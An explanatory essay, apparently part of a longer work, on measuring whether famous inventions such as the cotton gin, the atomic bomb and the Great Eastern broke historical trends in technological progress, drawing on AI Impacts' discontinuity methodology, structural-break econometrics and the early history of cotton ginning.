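# Technological Progress Before Famous Inventions, and Whether Inventions Break the Trend

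## The question and its basic terms

Researchers who study technological progress ask whether famous inventions continued an existing trend or broke sharply from it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that pulls cotton fibre off its seeds, followed decades in which other inventors had introduced faster gins, according to the AI Impacts case study *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020). Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful by weight over about a thousand years before the atomic bomb of 1945, which was some two thousand times as powerful by weight as the best of them, as Katja Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Popular history treats both inventions as turning points. Distinguishing a break from a continued trend requires measurements and a few defined terms.

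### The terms, and an invented record

A *performance metric* is a quantity that measures how well a technology does something, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. A *performance record* is a dated series of the best values known for that metric. A *trend* is the line or curve that a researcher fits to the record up to a given date and then extends forward. The cut-off date matters because a line fitted to the whole record would already include the invention under study. A *precursor* is an earlier device or method that did the same job, whether or not the famous invention descends from it. Eighteenth-century roller gins, for example, are precursors of Whitney's gin, although his machine used wire teeth instead of rollers.

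The remaining terms are easier to understand with numbers. The following made-up record gives the most grain, in bushels, that one worker could grind in a day.

| Year | Bushels per worker per day | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 100 | |
| 1805 | 105 | |
| 1810 | 110 | Mill A |
| 1815 | 115 | |
| 1820 | 120 | |
| 1825 | 165 | Mill B |
| 1830 | 170 | |
| 1835 | 175 | |
| 1840 | 180 | Mill C |
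| 1845 | 190 | |
| 1850 | 200 | |
| 1855 | 210 | |
| 1875 | 250 | Mill D |
| 1880 | 260 | |

Mill A is a smooth advance. The record had been rising by one bushel a year, and the new mill's output exactly matched that trend.

Mill B is a *discontinuity*, an abrupt advance well beyond the trend. Researchers usually state the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Mill B reached 165 bushels in 1825, when the trend value was 125. At the earlier rate of one bushel a year, the field would not have reached 165 until 1865, so Mill B came forty years early.

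Mill C is on the existing trend, but after it the record rises by two bushels a year instead of one. This is a *growth-rate change*, meaning a lasting change in how fast a metric improves, with or without a discontinuity at the start. Each five-year step between 1840 and 1855 adds ten bushels instead of the five expected at the old pace, so each step gains five years on the old trend. By 1855, after three steps, the record is fifteen bushels, or fifteen years, ahead of that trend.

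A discontinuity is an advance that is abrupt compared with past progress in the same field. Forty extra bushels equal forty years of progress in a trade that gains one bushel a year, but only four years in a trade that gains ten. A fast-improving technology can therefore make enormous advances without leaving its trend, while a slow-improving one can show a large discontinuity after a modest improvement.

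The measure also fails when there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a particular brand of scooter. The number of these scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every metric that starts at zero has a similar jump. The group therefore treats first appearances separately and looks for discontinuities in metrics that already had a record of progress.

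### Three separate questions

People arguing about whether an invention was "revolutionary" tend to conflate three questions: whether the field was already improving, whether the invention exceeded the trend, and whether progress was faster afterwards.

In the hypothetical record, these questions have different answers. The field was improving before Mills A, B and C. Of those three, only Mill B exceeded the trend, and progress after it went back to one bushel a year. Progress became faster only after Mill C, though a contemporary would have seen nothing unusual about that mill on the day it opened.

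Mill D is harder to classify because nobody had improved on 210 bushels in the twenty years before the new machine arrived in 1875. Extending the earlier trend of two bushels a year, which began in 1840, gives exactly 250 bushels in 1875. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a long pause followed by all the progress the trend predicted is not a discontinuity. A miller in 1875 would still have called the field stagnant and the machine a breakthrough, and someone who fitted the trend to only the twenty flat years would count it as a discontinuity. Neither choice of trend is obviously wrong.

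Averages can hide whether gains came suddenly or steadily. The record rose by 80 bushels between 1800 and 1840, an average of two a year, and it rose at the same average rate between 1840 and 1855. But more than half of the earlier gain came in one step, while the later gain was steady. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), a study of 1.74 million electronic-component records, opens by pointing out that a long-run growth rate cannot distinguish many small gains from a similar total gain made in a short interval.

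Real inventions fit several of these cases. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, resembles Mill B. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but it did not start an era of faster growth. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

However, jumps and faster growth often arrived together. Of the 38 trends in Grace's 2020 review, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress soon after, so it is worth recording the two separately and checking how often they coincide.

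### One invention, several metrics

The answers also depend on what the researcher measures. For cotton gins alone, AI Impacts lists possible measures including cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. A new gin might double output per worker but save its owner little because it costs more to build or damages the fibre.

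Whether the atomic bomb was a discontinuity depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the bomb advanced explosive power per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It finds no clear advance in explosive power per dollar, though it acknowledges that its evidence about cost is weak.

M'Hamdi and Jeong ask for the measured attribute, the benchmark of performance and the time resolution, so naming the metric is not quite enough. The time resolution is easy to overlook. Anyone who read the made-up record only in 1800 and 1850 would see what looked like a steady rise from 100 bushels to 200, with no sign of Mill B.

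A recent case from AI involves most of these distinctions. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several kinds of curve to four capability metrics. On three of them, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth metric, a set of programming problems that allows few attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. This exception is only moderately informative, because the fourth metric had about one year of data from before reasoning models, too little to test reliably whether the slope had changed.

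Performance metrics do not establish how important an invention was to society. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. A smooth advance can still transform an industry once it makes a product cheap enough or good enough for wide use. In 2020, Grace's impression was that fame and discontinuity were loosely related, though she had not checked this systematically. Many celebrated innovations were not discontinuous on the metrics her group examined, but nuclear weapons were.

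### Why forecasters ask

Forecasting a technology by extending its past trend assumes that the trend will continue. This is a sound default if large discontinuities are rare across technologies, and people who watch the right metric will then usually get some warning of a major change. If large discontinuities are common, the method will often fail, and it will do so when accurate forecasts matter most.

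Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, applied this reasoning to AI. One could estimate when machines will match human abilities from the current rate of improvement and the remaining distance, or watch how quickly automation replaces workers. These indicators are valuable if AI reaches that level through existing processes continuing, but much less informative if it gets there abruptly. The question about jumps should therefore be answered first, because it determines which other evidence is worth collecting.

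Whether inventions break the trend also affects what people should prepare for. AI Impacts argues that a discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would make very sudden events more likely and could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else. When progress is continuous, rivals normally have systems only slightly worse than the leader's, so a single new system is less likely to upset the balance of power.

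Forecasters still rely heavily on extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes how several groups extend trends in computing power, test scores and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The review notes that these methods are based on observable data and that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips. Its main reservation is that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. It recommends using monitoring systems that can detect a discontinuity as it happens.

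A change of slope can make a forecast as wrong as a jump can. One of the records in the RAND review tracks the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI agents complete in half of their attempts. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues calculate that, at this pace, agents would manage week-long tasks by the late 2020s, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if a more recent and faster pace persisted. Smooth progress, if it is fast enough, can therefore leave people only months between the first clear signs and the outcome they were worried about.

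Forecasters also have to decide, soon after an unusually large advance, whether it is a temporary boost or the beginning of a faster trend. A miller who took Mill B's gain as the new normal pace would have expected another 45 bushels by 1830, but the actual gain was five. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 essay about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, raises the same question about that model's gain. Forecasters need more than the first value after a break to answer it.

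### AI Impacts

The largest share of the historical cases comes from AI Impacts, which Paul Christiano and Katja Grace started as a website. At the time, Grace worked part-time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Christiano often collaborated with it. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) announced an expanded version of the site that January and set out its two premises. The first was that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The second was that existing data and careful reasoning can improve people's guesses about those details.

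Grace started the collection of abrupt advances in the same month. Some observers already expected a jump in AI, partly because a new algorithm can spread without new factories. Grace wanted to know how often comparable jumps had happened elsewhere and what had preceded them, such as a great intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon, or a large upfront investment.

At first, AI Impacts (2015) said it knew of only two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. In August 2015 it offered rewards of about $50 to $500 for new ones. It preferred large changes that took less than a year and appeared in a broad category of technology rather than in one version of one product. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu 2015) reported that the project had funding from Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation, had chosen which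 AI projects would receive the money.

By April 2020 the group had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, describes two uses for the results. Forecasters can take the frequency of past discontinuities as a starting estimate for AI, then revise it using evidence about AI itself. They can also check whether discontinuities tend to occur under the conditions that people cite when they predict one for AI. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped rather than choosing trends at random, so they offer the resulting frequency only as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

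## How historical performance records are built and discontinuities measured

Most old technologies have no continuous record of how well they worked, so researchers have to assemble one from scattered sources, fit a trend to it, and calculate how far an invention departed from that trend. Different people worked on the AI Impacts cases between 2015 and 2019 using varying methods, and in 2019 AI Impacts wrote down a common set of rules. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, but small choices at each step can change the result by decades or centuries.

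### Choosing a metric

AI Impacts first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, using social media questions, a reward offer and an image search for abrupt-looking graphs. Researchers then looked for metrics likely to show each jump. If someone suggested that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might look for data on hook strength, the yearly cost of hooks, or how many fish one hook could catch. Their choice of metrics depended heavily on what data they could find. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

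With enough ingenuity, anyone can construct a metric that jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries from one shop to one street, measured over the period when a household there discovered that the shop was the cheapest. AI Impacts excludes such contrived metrics, metrics nobody cares about, and close variants of a metric already known to contain a jump.

A reasonable metric can mislead if it measures what a technology could do rather than what its users obtained. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an investigation independent of AI Impacts, Nuño Sempere considered tracking the time needed to send a message around the world. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, official diplomatic messages typically took six hours to arrive, even though cables had linked Europe and North America for decades. A record of delivery time would therefore look very different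 from a record of signal speed.

The metric also determines which earlier achievements belong in the record. AI Impacts measures the Eiffel Tower of 1889 as a discontinuity of roughly 10,000 years among the tallest structures ever built, but of only 54 years among the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time. The all-time record had hardly changed since the Egyptian pyramids. The record for standing structures had dropped when medieval spires fell, and between 1874 and 1884 builders were raising it again by about two metres a year. Both metrics are sensible, but the second has a recent trend to compare the tower with.

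### Finding, grading and dating the values

After choosing a metric, AI Impacts' researchers either use an existing dataset or search online until they think they have found most of the readily available data. They search hardest for data from the years just before a suspected jump, because they measure the jump against the level and slope of the trend in those years. Different kinds of sources tend to have different errors.

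Makers' claims tend to be too high, because makers want customers and investors. Eli Whitney's estimate for his cotton gin was more than three times any credible figure for the improved versions that soon followed, so AI Impacts set it aside as an exaggeration.

Trial reports are usually better, since the testers measured the output and described the conditions. They can still overstate everyday performance if the trial was short, the machine new and the operator skilled. Machine names can also mislead. An 1879 report on trials of cotton gins for use in India gave outputs that were usually higher than AI Impacts' earlier figures for gins with similar names. The group attributes this to makers improving each type while keeping its name. A researcher who assigned the 1879 figure to the year that type of gin was first built would credit the original invention with decades of later improvement.

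Account books show what a workshop or plantation produced over a whole season, including breakdowns and idle days, so they are more likely to understate the best available performance than to exaggerate it. They may also omit the number of workers or their hours, in which case the researcher has to guess output per person.

Lists of records, such as the largest ships or the fastest flights, cover long periods and usually give exact dates. However, they contain only what somebody noticed and accepted as a record, and copying introduces mistakes. AI Impacts took its warship sizes from a dataset by Wikipedia contributors, which it spot-checked but did not vet thoroughly. The group's published table of record tonnages lists HMS *Inflexible*, launched in 1876, under 1867. The error did not affect the result, because the calculation used the correct year and gave a discontinuity of 33 years. The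 wrong year would have given 42 years.

Price series come closer to what buyers cared about, but they reflect wages, taxes, scarcity and changes in quality as well as technology, and old prices must be adjusted for inflation. English book prices fell sharply after the printing press was introduced. Grace notes that prices had recently been rising, and that a similarly large fall, attributed to paper replacing parchment, had come not long before. She considers the price data too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

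Researchers can control the conditions when they test surviving devices or replicas, but the results can be too low or too high. A worn original may perform worse than it did when new, a replica with modern steel and bearings may perform better than the original, and a modern operator may lack the skill that the machine required. Where no device survives, researchers can sometimes use physics to estimate its performance. The German military dismantled its Paris Guns, which shelled Paris in the First World War, but people knew where the shells had landed and roughly where a gun had stood. The distance between those points gives a good estimate of how high the shells went.

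Researchers then judge how credible each value is. For cotton gins, AI Impacts used only the claims it judged credible in its calculations, and warned that it might have misclassified some. There is no general formula for this step, so two careful people could grade the same claims differently and find different discontinuities.

For each date, AI Impacts enters the highest value that it is confident somebody had achieved. If the best machine of 1909 produced between 10 and 12 units, the group enters 10. This avoids crediting a machine with output it may not have had, but it can exaggerate the next advance. If the metric normally gains 0.1 units a year, an understatement of two units makes the next advance look larger by twenty years of normal progress. The group may therefore mention the higher figure when it would affect the next data point.

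AI Impacts uses a similar rule for dates. If an improvement happened at some time between 2010 and 2015, it uses 2015, by which time the improvement is known to have happened. For cotton gins, it used the date of each claim, though the machine described may have been built years earlier. Dating a new value five years too late makes the measured discontinuity five years smaller. This matters when the discontinuity is close to the ten-year threshold, but hardly at all when it is hundreds of years.

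### Fitting the trend and calculating the departure

AI Impacts tests a point for a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier points. It also does not test points whose values are too ambiguous or for which it expects that earlier data are missing, though it can still use these points to establish the trend.

The group assumes that progress is either linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, adding the same percentage each year, unless the record very clearly follows some other curve. It generally does not search for a better fit. It treats records that do not curve upwards as linear and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. Leaning towards exponential is the cautious choice for a rising metric because an exponential curve through two points is higher than the straight line through them beyond the second point, which leaves a smaller gap between the trend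 and the new value.

Researchers next decide how far back the trend should go. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they would probably measure the trend from 1967 when testing a 1992 value. They calculate the average rate of progress between the first and last points in the chosen period, instead of fitting a line to all the points. They then use one of two formulas to calculate the size of the discontinuity.

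For a linear trend:

years of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

For an exponential trend:

years of discontinuity = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ yearly growth rate − years elapsed

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas convert the advance into years of ordinary progress and then subtract the years that passed since the last value.

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

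If the metric had instead been growing exponentially at 1 percent a year, the same advance would be worth ln(800 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.01, or about 29 years of progress. Subtracting five years leaves a discontinuity of about 24 years. Most of this difference comes from the rate, not the shape of the curve. One percent of 600 is six units a year, and a straight line rising at that rate would give a discontinuity of 28 years.

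The shape of the trend alone can change the result. Suppose the record began at 400 units and reached 600 a century later. A straight line through these points gains two units a year and gives the 95 years already calculated. An exponential curve through the same points grows by about 0.4 percent a year and gives 66 years.

Using only the first and last points also makes the result sensitive to an error in either one. In the example, if the century-old value was really 450 and not 400, the yearly gain falls to 1.5 units and the linear result rises from 95 years to 128. An error of about 12 percent in one old number therefore turns a moderate discontinuity into a large one. A line fitted to every point would be less sensitive. AI Impacts defends this method on the grounds that its researchers have already selected a stretch of the record over which the average is a reasonable guide.

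AI Impacts generally waits for two fast advances in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend, and judges the third advance against that new rate. This prevents a single jump from resetting expectations, but it also means that a change in growth rate can register as a discontinuity. For example, a metric might rise from 100 units in 1800 to 150 in 1850, then gain a steady six units a year, with a surviving measurement every five years. The 1855 value is 25 years ahead of the old trend. The 1860 value is still about 16 years ahead, even with the previous advance included in the average rate since 1800. The 1865 value is exactly on the new trend. The method therefore records two moderate discontinuities, although the metric never jumped. This rule could explain some of the association that Grace noticed between jumps and faster growth.

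Dividing a record into periods can change which discontinuities are found. When AI Impacts measured land speed records against one straight line, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years. When it divided the same records into several periods, each with its own straight line, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

### Lost precursors and gaps in the record

Old records are full of gaps, which can distort the result in more than one way. If a machine built shortly before a famous invention is missing from the record, the invention appears to account for both advances. Suppose that in AI Impacts' example, a now-forgotten machine reached 700 units three years after the metric stood at 600, and the famous machine reached 800 two years later. At the old rate of two units a year, the forgotten machine was 47 years ahead and the famous one 48. Without the forgotten machine, the famous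 one appears to be 95 years ahead.

Such losses are probably common, because people are more likely to preserve the papers and machines of inventors who became famous. Researchers who start from a famous name will also find that inventor's work more easily than a rival's.

Gaps can also create false jumps early in a record. Suppose a metric's only known values are 10 units in the year 1000 and 20 units in 1500, a gain of one unit every fifty years. Craftsmen then improve their tools steadily for two centuries, but nobody records the progress until a traveller reports 100 units in 1700. At the earlier rate, the 80-unit gain would have taken 4,000 years. It took 200, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 3,800 years, even though no single tool was much better than the one before it. AI Impacts suspects something similar in its cotton data, where two gins from before Whitney's each appear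 to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend.

A false early jump can hide a real one later, because it makes the trend steeper and the next invention then needs a larger improvement to count as a jump. The direction of the error therefore depends on where the missing values fall. Grace mentions the same problem when she observes that most of the discontinuities in the AI Impacts collection come after 1800. Technology may have become more prone to jumps, but jumps are also easier to identify with confidence when more data survive.

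### The *Great Eastern* on three curves

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is a good test of how much a measured discontinuity depends on the past trend used for comparison, because nobody disputes that the ship was enormous. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the British Royal Navy's largest class of battleship as a stand-in. This is reasonable because the largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest naval ship, and in 1855 the record-holder, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4 percent larger than the navy's biggest. The record for all ships started at least as high as the naval record and ended only slightly above it, so it cannot have risen much faster.

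Most of the researchers' data were in builder's old measurement, a formula for cargo capacity that uses only a ship's length and width. This formula may exaggerate the advance made by steamships, which were longer for their width than sailing ships, so the researchers also repeated the calculation with displacement, which is the ship's weight. HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two iron-hulled armoured warships, is 77 years ahead of the trend by the old measurement and still 59 years ahead by displacement.

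By the old measurement, the naval record grew exponentially by about 0.43 percent a year, from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. Growth from 3,853 tons to 22,990 at that rate would take about 419 years, and subtracting the three years since 1855 puts the ship 416 years ahead of the trend, which is the published figure. Measuring by displacement instead gives 407 years. A linear trend through the same two naval records would put the ship almost 1,800 years ahead.

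However, the navy's ships had been growing faster than an exponential curve. AI Impacts found that their tonnage closely followed a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date:

tonnage = 1 ÷ (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line, and the naval figures followed that pattern quite closely. If extended, the line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula implies ships of unlimited size. The *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead of this curve by tonnage and 13 by displacement.

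Eleven years was the largest possible result, because only eleven years remained before the curve reached infinity. Even a ship a hundred times bigger could not have produced a higher figure, so the figure is almost no help in judging how unusual the ship was.

The hyperbola fits the naval data better. AI Impacts finds eleven discontinuities in naval tonnage using the usual trends and none using the hyperbola. But the curve could not have continued past 1869, and researchers who can choose any curve after seeing the data will usually find one that makes a jump look like part of the trend. AI Impacts guards against this by preferring simple curves, though it then counts some steady acceleration as a series of jumps.

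Sempere counts how many years the rest of the industry took to catch up, which avoids fitting a curve. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until the *Oceanic* in 1899, so the discontinuity is 41 years. This measure is easy to understand, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858, and it depends on what shipowners wanted as well as on what shipyards could build. The ship's losses are unlikely to have encouraged imitators. The 41-year gap is good evidence that the ship was far ahead of its time, but not that the industry needed four centuries, or even four decades, to learn how to build another.

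### Travelling around the world

Sempere also compiled record times for travelling around the world and measured four breaks on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. The linear measure is the number of days or hours saved. On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the travel time is equal progress, which corresponds to an exponential trend.

| Year | Change | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, logarithmic |
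|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyages improve on the first explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replace large expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft replace ships and trains | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

The 1870 journey is a large discontinuity by either method, though the two results differ by more than 1,200 years. Neither result is very reliable, because Sempere's data are good only from 1870 to 1961 and both results depend on a thin record of earlier voyages. Many of the early expeditions also explored or fought along the way, which makes their times hard to compare with those of a traveller on scheduled liners and trains. Sempere is most confident about the 1931 flight, which is a moderate discontinuity by both methods, at 11 and 40.5 years.

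Whether Gagarin's flight counts as a discontinuity depends on whether the trend is linear or logarithmic. The record time had been falling by 6.1 hours a year, and his 108-minute orbit cut it by 31 hours. That is about five years of progress in the four years since the previous record, so he was one year early on the linear trend. On the logarithmic trend, the record had been halving about once every seven and a half years, and he cut it by a factor of about 18, or slightly more than four halvings, so he was 27.5 years early.

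The logarithmic result is more believable. As Sempere points out, the linear trend would soon have predicted negative travel times. It was due to reach zero about a year after Gagarin's flight, so no journey could have been much more than a year ahead of the trend. The hyperbola similarly limited how far ahead of its trend the *Great Eastern* could be. A small discontinuity is therefore weak evidence that an advance was smooth unless the chosen curve allowed for a larger one.

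Sempere's series also covers several technologies. Ships improved, aircraft overtook them, and a rocket overtook the aircraft. Together, these changes produced a roughly exponential fall in travel time. Nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. A smooth record for a task can therefore contain abrupt changes in the technology that performs it.

### Judging whether a discontinuity is robust

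A new value can be many years ahead of the best-guess trend without being surprising if the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that several other trends would have fitted them equally well. For example, AI Impacts measured book production at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. Grace writes that in a noisy series with such wide spacing, a value will sometimes be a century ahead of the trend without any special cause.

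For this reason, AI Impacts adds the label "robust" when a researcher judges that the new value clearly departs from an established trend. Only 20 of the project's 88 discontinuities received the label. Grace says the judgment is her own, and she requires a larger jump when the earlier trend is more ambiguous.

The height of the tallest known structure took about seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Grace calls this discontinuity robust. The next record-holder, the Meidum Pyramid, is also more than a century ahead of the trend by the formula, but she does not call it robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after the jump at Djoser. She also doubts the thirteen-metre figure, which may leave out a temple about as tall as the platform beneath it. She thinks this error would not change the conclusion, because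 the Pyramid of Djoser would still be far taller than everything earlier if the figure were doubled.

These decisions are sensible, but another researcher could not reproduce them from a written rule. Grace expects that more careful work might change one or two entries in her list of ten large robust events, and she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. Her estimate is useful, but she also made the original judgments. A better check would be for a second researcher to grade the same graphs without seeing her answers.

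Economists have developed formal tests for a similar problem, called a structural break, in which the relationship between variables changes at some date. Applied to a technology, the simplest version fits a line to the logarithm of the metric:

before year T: ln(metric) = a + b × year

from year T: ln(metric) = a + b × year + J + s × (year − T)

In this model, J is the size of the jump and s is the change in slope, or growth rate. Dividing J by b gives the discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. The model can therefore estimate a jump and an acceleration separately, whereas AI Impacts' rule can misclassify one as the other.

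If the researcher knows the date of the possible break in advance, the standard method is the Chow test, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains. The researcher fits one line to all the data and separate lines to the data before and after the date, then checks whether the separate lines fit better by more than chance would explain. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a positive result may reflect a change at some other date. A researcher who tested the year of a famous invention could thus credit the invention with an acceleration that began twenty years earlier.

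The usual alternative is to calculate the test statistic for every permitted date and take the largest. Searching many dates makes a high value more likely by chance, so this test needs a higher threshold. Boldea and Hall recommend setting the threshold by simulation. The researcher generates hundreds of artificial series with similar noise but no break, runs the same search on each, and counts how often the largest value is at least as large as the one from the real data.

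*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) describes three advances, including tests for a break at an unknown date and a way to estimate that date. According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), the usual procedure is to choose the division of the data that leaves the smallest squared errors around the fitted lines. The range of plausible dates can be wide, and with some methods it can cover the whole sample. In that case the data may show that progress changed without showing that a particular invention changed it.

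Hansen's remaining advance concerns the difference between a trend that broke once and a series in which every shock has a permanent effect. In such a series, large steps are part of the normal random variation, so a sharp rise does not mean that the underlying process changed. AI Impacts' formula measures the distance from the trend but does not compare it with the size of the technology's usual steps.

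The formal tests are better suited to economic data than to most invention histories. Boldea and Hall note that researchers usually require each period between breaks to contain at least 15 percent of the observations. The explosives record that AI Impacts used has only five values before the atomic bomb, too few for a useful test. A break test looks for a lasting change in the trend, so it would probably treat the *Great Eastern*, one extreme ship followed by decades of smaller ones, as an outlier. Record values also violate the usual assumptions about noise, because a list of records leaves out every attempt that did not set a record.

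A formal test would not remove the effect of selection either. Searching for the largest break in one series requires a stricter threshold, and a valid threshold would also have to account for AI Impacts' earlier search through about ninety suggestions.

For long records with frequent measurements, a formal test is clearly better than one person's judgment. For short records, a practical substitute is to repeat the calculation with every plausible curve, starting date and disputed value, and to call the discontinuity robust only if it appears every time. Gagarin's flight would fail this check and the 1931 flight would narrowly pass.

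Break tests need data from after the event, which is a further problem for forecasters. Under the 15 percent rule, a forecaster with forty years of annual values before a suspected break must wait about seven years to test for it.

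## Cotton ginning before Eli Whitney

People had ginned cotton with rollers for well over a thousand years before Eli Whitney invented his gin in 1793, and their machines had recently improved a good deal. In the familiar American account, people picked the seeds out by hand until Whitney's machine created the cotton economy of the South. A historian who reviewed Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) thought the book had refuted this account, which the reviewer found in all five textbooks on the office shelf. Whether Whitney's gin exceeded the trend is harder to establish, because the surviving output figures are poor and planters cared about more than output.

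### From rollers to teeth

Ginning means separating cotton fibre, or lint, from its seeds. John Lienhard's *Ginning Cotton* (University of Houston) estimates that a 500-pound bale of lint came with about five million seeds. Lienhard needed twenty seconds to pull one seed loose, and at that pace cleaning a bale would take about thirteen years. Practised workers were much faster. *Eli Whitney Patents Cotton Gin* (Handy, 2020), a reprint of an 1896 government bulletin, puts the usual hand-cleaning task at four pounds of lint a week, on top of field work.

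How hard it is to separate cotton fibre from its seeds depends on the plant. Long-staple cotton, such as Sea Island, has smooth black seeds that come away easily, but in the United States it grew only near the coast. Short-staple or Upland cotton grew across much of the South, but its fibres cling to fuzzy green seeds. Some Upland strains had smooth seeds, but they were less productive. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) cites a test in which plants from fuzzy seed yielded 40 percent lint, compared with 28 percent for plants from smooth seed.

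*Development of the Cotton Gin* (Hughs, Holt and colleagues, 2020), a history by engineers, most of them at the US Department of Agriculture, traces the simplest gin to at least the fifth century. It was a thin rod about a foot long, which the ginner rolled over cotton on a flat stone or board like a rolling pin. The pressure pushed the seeds away from the fibre, and the ginner needed skill to avoid crushing them.

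The churka, a cotton gin that people in Asia and the Middle East used for centuries, has two narrow rollers that turn in opposite directions. The rollers pull the fibre through a gap too small for the seeds, which drop away in front. Colonists were using gins of this type in North America by 1750 and probably earlier.

Later roller gins kept this principle but changed how the machine was powered and fed. The foot gin had a treadle and a flywheel, so the ginner had both hands free to feed in the cotton. Barrel gins combined several sets of rollers on one frame and ran on animal, water or wind power, but each set still needed its own attendant, so output per person barely rose. Joseph Eve's 1788 gin fed in the cotton automatically, which removed the need for skilled ginners.

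Whitney replaced the rollers of earlier gins with wire teeth set in a wooden cylinder. The teeth pulled the fibre through slots in a metal bar that were too narrow for the seeds, and a revolving brush swept the lint off the teeth. The teeth tended to work loose, and the ginner had to stop regularly to dig out the cleaned seeds. In 1796 Hodgen Holmes of Augusta, Georgia, patented a version that fixed both problems. It used circular saws instead of wire teeth, and the seeds fell out through an opening in the bottom while the machine ran. Gins for Upland cotton still use this design, known as the saw gin.

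| Gin | Power | Pounds of lint per worker per day |
|---|---|---|
| Single roller | Hand | about 1 |
| Churka | Hand crank | about 5 |
| Foot gin | Treadle | about 25 |
| Whitney's gin, 1793 | Hand crank | 50 as a set task, 60 to 80 at best |
| McCarthy's roller gin, 1840 | One horse | 150 to 200 |

These figures come from different periods and different kinds of cotton, so small differences between them mean little. The foot-gin figure is Whitney's own estimate of his competition. The figure for his gin comes from his 1793 letter to Thomas Jefferson, which describes one Black worker who usually finished the 50-pound task by one in the afternoon. For ten or fifteen days in a row, the same man cleaned 60 to 80 pounds and still left before sunset.

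Whitney made much larger claims in his petitions than in his letter to Jefferson. In his patent application of June 1793, *Cotton gin petition*, he wrote that two people using horse or water power could clean as much cotton as a hundred with ordinary gins. In 1812 he told Congress that one man could do the work of a thousand, according to the transcript in DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Request to Renew his Cotton Gin Patent*. Part of the difference may be real, since Whitney noted in the letter, which *Struggle to Patent the Cotton Gin* (2020) reprints, that his hand-turned machine was at most a third of the size he could conveniently build. But he wrote both petitions to obtain an exclusive right, and neither describes a day's work in as much detail as the letter.

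### Whitney against Holmes

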